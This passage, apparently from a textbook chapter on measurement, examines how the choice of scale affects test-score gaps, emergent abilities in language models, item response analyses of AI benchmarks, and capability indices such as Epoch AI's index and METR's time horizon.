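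The two methods agreed on 47 of the 59 teachers in the top quarter. If the top quarter received a bonus, 24 teachers would get it under one method but not the other. Three teachers moved between the top quarter and the bottom quarter. The scale may not explain all of this disagreement, because the ordinal method is also less sensitive to noise and gives more credit for gains spread over many pupils than for large gains by a few.

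Bond and Lang's study tests rescaling more directly. Earlier research had found that the gap in reading scores between Black and white American children was modest when they started kindergarten but grew quickly over the next few years. Bond and Lang searched for the order-preserving scales on which this gap grew least and most, and then for the scale on which early scores correlated most strongly with later ones. They used a survey that followed 11,414 children from kindergarten and another with about 2,800 scores in each grade. The table gives the gaps from kindergarten to third grade, in standard deviations.

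| Scale | Survey of 11,414 children | Survey with about 2,800 scores per grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.61 |
| Least growth | 0.46 to 0.51 | 0.24 to 0.06 |
| Most growth | 0.11 to 0.75 | 0.05 to 0.63 |
| Best prediction | 0.47 to 0.73 | 0.24 to 0.19 |

The scales for least and most growth are extreme by design. In the smaller survey, they are nearly flat with a few large jumps, which Bond and Lang call implausible. The scale for best prediction is harder to dismiss, since Bond and Lang did not choose it for its effect on the gap. On that scale, the gap grew more slowly in the larger survey and shrank slightly in the smaller one. About 18% of the third graders in the smaller survey scored above the highest kindergarten score, so the kindergarten data gave no basis for scaling that part of the range. The results show that the gap's growth depends heavily on the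 scale, but they don't establish that the gap stayed the same.

One finding from the larger survey did survive. After Bond and Lang adjusted for family background and a few other factors, such as birth weight and the number of children's books at home, the gap at the start of kindergarten almost disappeared on all four scales. The adjusted gap in third grade varied more across the scales, from 0.17 to 0.31.

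Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, tied test scores to how much education pupils eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap between Black and white pupils was large and roughly constant across the grades. Tying scores to education gives the scale a meaningful unit, but researchers still have to choose an outcome and how to express it. Bond and Lang note that tying scores to wages would give a different scale from tying them to the logarithm of wages.

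### Sudden abilities in language models

In 2022, researchers described "emergent abilities" of language models. Smaller models performed no better than chance on a task, but performance rose sharply once models passed a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples. Such abilities are hard to predict from the performance of smaller models.

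Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jumps came from researchers' choice of metric. Quanta Magazine reported, for example, that larger models got steadily more digits right on addition problems. A benchmark that gives credit only for a completely correct answer can make that steady progress look sudden.

Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, so its chance of getting the whole answer right is p⁵. If p rises steadily across five models, from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the chance of a correct answer rises from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. Both measures rank the models in the same order, so switching between them is an order-preserving change of scale. The claim that the ability appeared suddenly depends on the curvature of the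 trend, which such a change can create or remove.

If models make no progress at all until they reach a certain size, though, no change of scale can turn that flat line into a rising one. But it is hard to show that there was no progress, since a coarse score can hide small improvements. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends using a continuous score where possible, separating easy tasks from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking inside the model for progress that precedes the visible jump.

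Later studies found jumps that a continuous metric did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models from successive stages of training, using two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. All three improved markedly once the model's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain level. This is good evidence that right-or-wrong marking did not cause every jump, but the sharpness of the improvement still depends on the scales used for both performance and loss.

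*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. In some cases, models trained from different random starting points fall into two clusters, one weak and one strong. Rescaling the scores could narrow the gap, but it couldn't put any models in it.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, at the same point in training. Unrelated choices of scale are unlikely to produce jumps at the same point, so this is better evidence of a real change than a jump in one measure. But the models were small, and changes in their vocabulary may not be a good guide to how large models acquire abilities such as reasoning.

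*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that some emergence is a mirage and some isn't, and suggests that the difference depends on the task and on how the model learns. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a jump on one metric is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, but their argument doesn't show that every change was gradual.

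### When ordinary statistics are good enough

Researchers routinely average scores without having shown that the intervals are equal. Larroulet Philippi notes that they do this with happiness and depression scores to judge whether social policies and antidepressants work.

The best-known defence is a story that the psychometrician Frederic Lord published in 1953, which Walker retells. A retired professor sells football numbers to students from a vending machine. The first-year students complain that their numbers are lower than everyone else's, so he consults a statistician, who averages the numbers and shows that a random draw would hardly ever give the first-years numbers so low. When the professor protests that nobody can do arithmetic with football numbers, the statistician replies that "the numbers don't know that", meaning that the calculation works the same way whatever the numbers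 stand for.

The statistician is right because the question is whether the machine gave out the numbers at random, which is a question about the numbers themselves. Answering it doesn't require equal intervals, and neither does a developer's check on whether a system now solves more of the same 100 items. But the statistician's calculation would not show that the first-years are worse at football, or how much worse.

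Treating the intervals between scores as equal can also be reasonable for some claims about ability. Bond and Lang quote a 1966 paper by the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who thought this assumption usually did little harm in "rough and ready" studies of how two things are related, but was a much more serious problem for something as fragile as a change score.

Between 30% and 70%, the relationship between percentages and log-odds is almost linear, so a correlation based on scores in this range would be nearly the same on either scale, and a gain of 20 percentage points would exceed a gain of 10 on both. Closer to 0% or 100%, the relationship is no longer close to linear, and the larger gain in percentage points can be the smaller gain in log-odds, as it was for systems A and B.

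## Checking the items of an AI benchmark

Many leaderboards publish only a percentage for each AI system, but most of the checks described so far need the full record of answers. This is a table with a row for each system, a column for each question and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, another chapter of its textbook on AI measurement, calls this table the response matrix and lists 69 benchmarks that have one. A system's raw score is the sum of its row, and two systems can have almost the same score even if they answered very different questions correctly.

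### Two models 14 answers apart

In November 2026, Luo and colleagues published an analysis of 1,348 language models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. The answers came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face. A variant of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model got 3,253 questions right, and a 70-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek got 3,239. The Phi model solved 1,086 questions that the DeepSeek model got wrong, and the DeepSeek model solved 1,072 that the Phi model got wrong, so their results differed on more than a third of the benchmark. If a coin toss had decided which model solved each of those questions, their scores would differ by 14 or more over three-quarters of the time.

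To find out what separates models with similar totals, the researchers added a term to the Rasch model. It gives every model and every question a position on a two-dimensional map:

log-odds of success = overall performance + easiness − distance from model to question

On the fitted map, questions from the same task often clustered by correct answer. In the Web of Lies task, the correct answer is "Yes" for 122 questions and "No" for 128. One model got every "Yes" question right and every "No" question wrong, and another did the reverse. The records don't include the models' answers, but a model that always gave the same answer would produce this pattern. It would score about 50% on this task, but if the task had 200 "Yes" questions and 50 "No" questions, a model that always answered "Yes" would score 80%.

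Luo and colleagues then estimated an answer effect for each model and each of 41 correct answers, such as "Yes", "True", the letter B or the number 8. A positive effect for "Yes" means the model does better on questions whose answer is "Yes" than the rest of the formula predicts. They averaged each model's answer effects over all the questions and ranked the models by average log-odds, with and without this average effect.

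| | Phi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,253 | 3,239 |
| Average answer contribution (log-odds) | +0.84 | −1.30 |
| Rank with the contribution | 396 | 344 |
| Rank without it | 814 | 97 |

Most models moved much less, with a median change of 61 places.

The argument for removing the contribution is that a habit of answering "Yes" isn't reasoning ability, and the points it earns depend on the answer key. Some of the pattern also comes from how testers score multiple-choice questions. In a second experiment, with 18 models and 2,399 questions from four benchmarks, the researchers kept the prompt the same but compared either the probabilities of the labels, such as "(B)", or those of the options' full text. Questions with the same correct answer grouped together more strongly when they used the labels.

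For other purposes, it makes sense to leave in the contribution of the model's habits. If a company plans to use a model in software that reads a "Yes" or "No", those habits will affect its work there too. Questions with different answers can also differ in content. Counting eight objects is harder than counting three, so an effect for the number 8 may partly reflect skill.

The size of the contribution also depends on a convention. Adding the same amount to all of a model's answer effects and subtracting it from the model's overall performance would leave every predicted chance unchanged, so the researchers had to choose a zero point. They made each model's 41 effects sum to zero. Removing the contribution then amounts to giving the 41 answers equal weight, however many questions have each one. Seventeen of these answers are numbers from one object-counting task, which has 4% of the questions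 but gets 41% of the weight in this part of the score. DeepSeek did relatively well on that task, which accounts for part of its rise. If the researchers had instead made each model's effects average zero over the 5,761 questions, removing the contribution would have changed no ranks.

The second ranking is therefore not simply the first with a bias removed. In the experiment with 18 models, removing label effects also lowered the correlation between the ranking and the one based on the options' full text, from 0.98 to 0.90. Luo and colleagues conclude that preferring one ranking requires a stated target, such as performance under the conditions in which people will use the model, and they recommend reporting both. Their leaderboard data lacked some details of model versions and test settings. The two models' adjusted ranks hardly changed when the researchers restarted the fitting procedure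 from slightly different values.

### Using correlations to find faulty questions

Truong and colleagues ask what the answers should look like if the common practice of reporting totals is justified. If the total contains all the information about ability, the Rasch model holds, which implies that no two questions should correlate negatively. Their proof of this implication needs only the conditions of Grayson's theorem, so the method can also be used when questions differ in discrimination, which the Rasch model does not allow.

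They applied it to nine benchmarks, each with 252 to 5,693 questions answered by 40 to 91 models. For each benchmark, they picked 50 questions that correlated unusually poorly with the others and had specialists inspect them, with two licensed medical professionals among those checking the medical tests. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) had flaws. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as faulty, and the new inspection found 16 more.

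Some of the flaws were in the marking. For one GSM8K question, the program accepted $7 but rejected $7.00. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had misread the numeral 7 as a 3, which left a question with no correct option. One safety question used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that took the word literally did better. Such a question can easily correlate negatively with the rest of the test, because it rewards misunderstanding. The marking errors matter even to someone who makes no claim about ability, because they make the count of correct answers wrong.

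The researchers also had OpenAI's o1, a language model, review the first 100 GSM8K questions. People judged about 30 of these faulty, nearly all because of the marking. Of the questions that o1 flagged, 98% were among those 30 or so. High precision doesn't show how many faulty questions a method misses. None of the statistical signals found every known fault in GSM8K, and a question that every model fails has no correlations to examine.

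A low correlation can also mean that a question tests a different skill from the rest. Deleting every flagged question would make the benchmark narrower and be open to Michell's complaint about test developers who drop items until the rest fit. Having experts check the flagged questions for actual errors avoids this. Correcting those errors can change the rankings a great deal when most systems score near the top. Truong and colleagues report that an earlier revision of GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

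### Scoring by estimated ability

An evaluator can keep all the questions but weight them unequally. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* replaces accuracy with an estimate of ability from the item response model in which both difficulty and discrimination vary. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination for six popular benchmarks, using the answers of 102 models. They then tested six other models at many points during training, which gave 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark.

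The method also chooses the questions. After each answer, it updates the ability estimate and picks the unused question with the most information at that ability:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

Here a is the question's discrimination and P is the estimated chance that the model answers it correctly. The product P × (1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so weak models get easier questions than strong ones. When P is one half, a question with a discrimination of 2 provides 16 times as much information as one with a discrimination of 0.5.

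The table shows two kinds of error, and lower numbers are better. The first is the average difference between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another meant to test the same capability. The second is how much the score varies from one checkpoint to the next, relative to its overall change during training.

| Error | Questions | Accuracy, random questions | Ability, random questions | Ability, chosen questions |
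|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank error | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Jumpiness | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Jumpiness | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 10 questions, estimating ability improves the ranking considerably. With 500, it reduces the rank error by less than one place, which fits Sijtsma and colleagues' finding that totals rank test takers about as well as estimated abilities do. Choosing the questions adaptively, by contrast, halves the jumpiness even with 500 questions. It also avoids most mislabelled questions, since they tend to have low discrimination. In sessions of 100 questions from the knowledge test MMLU, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, and the adaptive method included 0.01.

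Near the end of one model's training, its accuracy on a commonsense test was no longer clearly rising, but its estimated ability continued to increase. This is good evidence that the model was still improving. It doesn't establish by how much, because the estimates are on the log-odds scale, and it is doubtful that equal intervals on that scale represent equal differences in ability.

The method works poorly for a new model that is better than all 102 original models. Every question that none of the originals solved gets the same maximum difficulty, whether it is fairly hard or nearly impossible. The researchers recommend refitting the item response models regularly with answers from newer systems.

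### The same questions in other languages

The adaptive method gives different questions to different models, so its scores are comparable only if each question's difficulty and discrimination stay the same for models outside the original group. Translating the questions allows a related test, because the same models can answer the same questions in several languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 102 models on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions from a general-knowledge test in seven languages.

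Item response models, fitted separately in each language, ranked the questions by difficulty and by how sharply they separated strong AI models from weak ones. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for an identical order, the languages' agreement on difficulty was 0.54 for mathematics and between 0.51 and 0.66 for the six subject areas of the general-knowledge test. Agreement on how sharply questions separated the models was only 0.19 for mathematics and 0.13 to 0.32 for general knowledge. A question that separates strong models from weak ones in English may therefore do so much less well in Swahili.

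Some languages are harder for the models overall, so the researchers adjusted for this by using the quarter of the questions with the most stable difficulty as a reference. After the adjustment, 48% of the remaining mathematics problems and 32% of the remaining general-knowledge questions still differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The average shift in difficulty was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of success. In any comparison of this kind, a change that also affects the reference questions looks like a difference between the languages.

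Across languages, the order of the models was more stable than the properties of the questions. Dhar and colleagues chose the more informative half of the questions in one language and used them to rank new models in another. When they chose by difficulty alone, the ranking correlated with the full-test ranking at 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for general knowledge. When they also used discrimination, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.78. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* relies heavily on discrimination, so its item values need a new check before they are reused for a translated benchmark.

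The study included only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and every question was a translation from English. Larger models might handle the translations more evenly, and questions originally written in Swahili might behave differently.

### Stable rankings and falling scores

*Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, Paul's paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares how rankings and scores change when the questions change. Across 264,761 paraphrased questions, the rankings within each group of models stayed largely the same, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9. A tau of 0.9 means that two rankings without ties put 95% of pairs in the same order.

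Scores fell when the new test differed in structure as well as wording. They fell from 84.6% to 0.37% between two versions of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, and from 93.9% to 77.8% between two versions of SWE-bench, where systems fix real software problems. The ranking on SWE-bench stayed the same. Paul argues that reliable scores are enough to rank systems, but that a claim about capability needs evidence that they succeed on kinds of questions outside the benchmark.

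The systems thus kept their SWE-bench order on the new version, but their percentages changed. This suggests that the percentage describes a system together with a set of tasks. If 93.9% were the amount of a system's bug-fixing ability, that ability would have shrunk when the tester changed the tasks.

Harder questions lower the score of a system whose ability hasn't changed, so a fall doesn't necessarily mean that the old score exaggerated what the system could do. Suppose that the Rasch model holds across both versions of SWE-bench and all the tasks within each version are equally difficult. A fall from 93.9% to 77.8% would then mean that the new tasks are about 1.5 units harder. The fall on ARC-AGI would require a difference of 7.3 units. To show that the systems had learned something too narrow, a researcher would need independent evidence that the new questions aren't that much harder.

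A ranking that stays the same when questions are paraphrased is also limited evidence about ability. All the models might have learned to handle the same narrow type of question, some better than others, and rewording wouldn't reveal this. Tied scores can also hide differences. Paul found two models that both scored 100% but differed about 40-fold in how sensitive they were to paraphrase.

*On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* makes a similar distinction and explains when rankings can be trusted. A distortion that affects every model alike can change all the scores without changing the ranking. But some models may have seen a question that others haven't, and a distortion that helps only some models can change the ranking too.

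### Test takers with a common ancestor

Statistical models of test answers usually treat each test taker as a separate source of evidence. This is often reasonable for pupils from different schools, but many language models are variants of the same few originals. Truong and colleagues note that benchmarks often test fewer than 100 models, many with similar training data and designs. Their method found faulty questions more reliably with more models from more organisations. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

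*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If a question has three wrong options and two models each pick one at random, they will agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Across data sets with up to 349 models, models agreed more often when they had the same developer, the same underlying design or a similar size. More accurate models also made more similar errors. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this, since good models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

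Models with shared ancestry give a less precise estimate of a question's difficulty than the same number of unrelated models. The loss can be calculated with the design effect formula used earlier for groups of similar questions. Suppose 100 models come in ten families of ten, and answers to a question correlate at 0.5 within each family. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so the 100 models give about as much information about the question's difficulty as 18 unrelated ones.

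The estimate of a question's difficulty can also be biased. If 70 of the 100 models descend from Llama, a question that suits Llama will look easy. A new model from another family may fail it, and an item response model will then treat the failure as stronger evidence of low ability than it should. Adding more Llama variants would make the estimate look more precise without correcting the bias.

Evaluators could give each family less weight if they knew how closely the models were related. The PhyloLM method estimates relatedness from the models' outputs. It treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a reply as a variant of that gene. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares PhyloLM with another measure of similarity on 30 models. The two measures rank pairs of models differently, so a correction for ancestry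 would depend on which measure the evaluator chose.

Related models can still answer differently. Luo and colleagues compared two versions of the same Mistral model with different final training. Their total scores on BBH differed by only 17 correct answers. But on one task, one version did about 30 percentage points better when the correct answer was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. Treating every family as a single test taker would discard this information.

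For AI agents, it can be unclear what the test taker is. An agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in steps. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, the 128 entries for one benchmark of command-line tasks combine 42 models with 31 scaffolds. An item response model fitted to these entries estimates the ability of each combination. To compare the models alone, an evaluator has to run them with the same scaffold or estimate the scaffold's effect separately.

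### Questions that some models have already seen

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. If every model had memorised a question, it would be easy for all of them and would no longer distinguish between them. Contamination is a harder problem when only some models were trained on the question, because one value can't describe its difficulty for all of them.

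Suppose two systems have ability 0 and take a test of 100 questions with difficulty 2. Each has a 0.12 chance of solving an unfamiliar question, so the first has an expected score of about 12. The second has memorised the answers to 20 of the questions, so its expected score is about 30. An item response model with the same difficulties for both systems will estimate the second system's ability at about 1.1. Because of the 20 memorised answers, the model will then predict a higher chance of success on every question, including ones that the system has never seen.

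Comparing a model's accuracy on questions it has probably seen with its accuracy on the others can be a misleading test for memorisation. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs of memorisation in a model's internal activity, explains that easy questions are often short and formulaic, which also makes them more likely to recur online. A model could therefore do better on the suspect questions just because they are easier, even if having seen them gave it no advantage.

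The proposed solution is to estimate difficulty from reference models that are older than the benchmark or whose training data is known to be clean. The evaluator then compares suspect questions with others of similar difficulty. This works only if such models exist and are good enough. If they all fail the hardest questions, their answers can't show which of those are harder. *Excess Separability* also warns that the signs of memorisation are too noisy to establish that any single question was memorised, so it uses them only to compare groups of questions.

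Another check compares groups of models one question at a time. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies it to a safety benchmark by sorting the models into three bands of similar ability and calculating two groups' odds of passing each question within each band. Suppose that in one band, 15 of 20 models from the first group pass a question and 10 of 20 from the second do. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 3. A similar ratio in the other bands would suggest that the question is easier for the first group than for the second at equal ability.

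This check could find a few leaked questions, but it can miss leaks spread across the whole test because, like Zheng and Yang's check, it estimates ability from the same answers it checks.

Using only new questions avoids contamination but makes scores harder to compare. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from recent programming competitions, so testers can choose ones that appeared after a model's training. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that some older models in its records answered only 713 or 880 of the 1,055 problems. Testers who compare these models' percentages with those of newer models are assuming that the added problems are as hard as the old ones. To avoid that assumption, they need enough shared problems to put both groups of models on one scale.

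A developer can also tune a system to a benchmark's style without leaking any of its questions, for example by training the system on thousands of similar problems. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that one benchmark can support different inferences about systems with different histories of such tuning. An evaluator therefore needs evidence about each pairing of benchmark and system. A high score on a school mathematics test may be good evidence of general mathematical skill in one system but much weaker evidence in another that was trained mainly on problems of that type.

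### Difficulties estimated from people

Exam boards often know how hard their questions are because thousands of people have answered them. Using these difficulty values to convert an AI system's raw score into an ability on the human scale assumes that the questions have the same difficulties for the system as for people. But a question about an obscure date may be hard for most people and easy for a language model trained on text that repeats the answer many times.

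*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compares language models' answers with human data, using both classical test theory and item response theory. The models' answers were not human-like enough, and neither using smaller models nor adjusting how widely the models spread their probabilities over the options fixed this. Their answers were slightly more human-like in reading comprehension than in other subjects. The researchers had public data for only a fairly small number of questions, with summaries of the human answers instead of each person's record. These results justify caution about human difficulty values, but they don't show how large the errors would be on any particular exam.

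If a person gets 60 questions right on an exam and an AI system gets 70 right on the same exam, the system has still answered more of those questions correctly. It is less certain that the system has more ability. If the system is better at recalling facts and the person is better at interpreting diagrams, the mix of questions may decide which of them scores higher, as it did with algebra and geometry.

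Evaluators could instead estimate the questions' difficulties from AI systems' answers, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* does. They would then have to decide which systems to include, how much weight to give to closely related ones, and what to do about questions that some systems had already seen. Exam boards face similar choices when they pick a sample of pupils, but the population of AI systems changes much faster, so a difficulty estimated from last year's models may be inaccurate for this year's.

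## Judging the scales that replace raw AI scores

A benchmark stops separating AI systems once most of them score near 100%, which can happen within months. Several groups have therefore built scales that avoid this problem. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one index. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system has a 50% chance of completing. The General Scales project rates each system on 18 abilities and each task on how much it demands of each ability.

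| | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR time horizon | General Scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for one system | one number, such as 150 | a length of time, such as 5 hours | 18 ability levels |
| What sets the zero | two reference models | no time at all | a task that makes no demand |
| What sets the unit | the gap between the same two models | the minute | written descriptions of each level |

What the gaps and ratios on each scale can mean depends largely on the last two rows.

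### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They assume that a model's percentage on a benchmark follows the curve

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. This is the item response formula with a whole benchmark in place of a single item.

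They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but some models were tested on both easy and hard benchmarks, which links the two. A model tested only on hard benchmarks can therefore be placed on the same scale as one tested only on easy ones.

The scale's zero and unit are conventions, as they are for ability in an item response model. Ho and colleagues fixed them by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65, a ratio of 1.66.

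The public index uses a different convention. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI stretches and shifts its estimates so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If we do the same to the 2025 estimates, using the paper's value of 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 scores 125. GPT-5's score is then only 1.2 times GPT-4's, so a ratio of two index values doesn't measure anything about the models.

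Epoch AI agrees that an index value means nothing by itself, but describes the scale as linear, which is a claim that it is an interval scale. In theory, a ten-point jump should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150.

In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, and within a week it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra, whose score had been 166 when Lee analysed its results in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so a model's score can change when results for other models arrive.

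AI gained 20 points on the scale between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and has gained 24 points since. These gains cover separate parts of the scale, so we can conclude that AI has improved more since GPT-5 only if a point represents the same amount of improvement across the scale.

### Where the index gets its intervals

Suppose three models score 50%, 70% and 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. On the logistic curve, the gaps in capability are 0.85 and 1.35. If the score instead rises in a straight line with capability until it reaches 100%, the gaps are equal. The scores are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of curve.

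Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve as a smooth version of the straight line, and also fitted the straight line, clipped at 0% and 100%, as a check. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, reports that the two fitted almost equally well. One explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the other 86.8%. The essay, by Gregory Lewis, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026 and is the most detailed criticism of these scales. (The "y-axis" is the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress over time.)

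Lewis considers the choice between these two curves a fairly minor problem. It can change the gap between two successive versions of a model, but hardly affects the overall trend, because plausible curves are all roughly straight in the middle. With enough data, researchers can also find out which curve is right. Chess ratings were once based on a normal curve, but switched to a logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmarks provide much noisier evidence about the extremes, where the curves differ most.

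He is more worried about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Results from several benchmarks can rule out a proposed curve only under that assumption. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, changes to those curves can offset any stretching of the capability scale, so the results determine only the order of the models.

The curve relating ability to expected score probably does differ in shape between benchmarks, because each benchmark combines several questions. On the earlier test with five easy items and five very hard ones, the expected score rises slowly around 50%, where a logistic curve would be steepest. So a benchmark's overall score may not follow a logistic curve even if every question does.

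There is another problem that remains even if the formula fits perfectly. Write S for exp(C) and T for exp(D), and the same formula becomes

expected score = Sᵃ / (Sᵃ + Tᵃ)

Every model has the same expected score on every benchmark as before, but the gaps between models are different.

| Model | C | S |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4.95 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 8.08 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 14.15 |

On the C scale, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is slightly larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. On the S scale, it is almost twice as large. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on the C scale, which is linear growth. On the S scale, the same trend is exponential growth of about 73% a year. No benchmark result could show which description is right, because both predict the same results. The word "linear" here describes how the researchers chose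 to write the formula, as with sums and products in the case of momentum.

A given number of points has a fixed meaning in the Rasch model, where one unit of ability always multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. On the index, the effect depends on the benchmark, because benchmarks have different slopes. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. Ten more points on the index multiply the odds corresponding to the expected score by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

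People's impressions don't always match the scale, despite Epoch AI's remark about equally impressive jumps. In a passage that Lewis quotes, Ho and colleagues estimated that capability may have risen twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as it had between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but noted that many people found the later step less impressive. They suggested that people had got used to progress through the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that sparse data had made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis argues that the intervals come from the model's assumptions and were never likely to match anyone's sense of progress. Impressions are weak evidence about amounts of capability, but they are relevant here because Epoch AI's remark is about how impressive the jumps are.

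### One number for several abilities

The index also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this isn't true, but they wanted to see whether the simplest approach would still be useful. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. But its errors varied by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on a benchmark involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

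Epoch AI now publishes separate values for some subjects, on the same scale as the general index. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, however, Astra trailed Fable by 164 to 167. The overall ranking therefore depends partly on how many benchmarks of each kind are in the index, just as the ranking of two systems depended on the mix of algebra and geometry.

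*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four, for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. By these estimates, the best models had passed every group of people on scientific knowledge, but human experts were still ahead on fluid intelligence. The extra dimensions make the results less stable. Four of the ten runs reached a different solution, which shifted the projected dates for overtaking people by a few months to several years.

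The mix of benchmarks also changes over time. The index began to rise faster around the middle of 2024, when developers were starting to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. Lewis suggests that the index may have accelerated partly because its mix of benchmarks had shifted towards tasks the new models were good at. He found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, as he would expect if this had happened.

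He calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may be better at separating models, or the older ones may have shallow slopes because most models in the data score near the maximum on them.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports an acceleration on three metrics, but not on WeirdML. The acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted those two subjects, where a computer can easily check the answers, so progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. Lewis's explanation and Epoch AI's could both be true, and both are reasons not to read the bend in the curve as a change in AI capability in general.

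A high value on the index also doesn't guarantee that a model is competent at a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two top models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

### METR's time horizon

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how METR arrives at a time horizon. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete each task. They then estimate how a system's chance of success depends on that time, and find the task length at which the chance is 50%. Lewis gives the formula as

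log-odds of success = a(log h − log t)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the system's time horizon and a is a slope fitted for that system.

If the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are (h/t)ᵃ. A system with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1 has odds of 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task, which is an 80% chance. On a four-hour task, its odds are 1 to 4, a 20% chance. With the same horizon and a slope of 0.5, it would reach an 80% chance only on tasks shorter than four minutes. For this reason, METR also reports horizons for 80% success.

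The formula has the same structure as the one behind the index, but the difficulty of each task is based on how long it takes people. A minute is a unit that everyone understands, and zero minutes is a real zero, so time horizons form a ratio scale.

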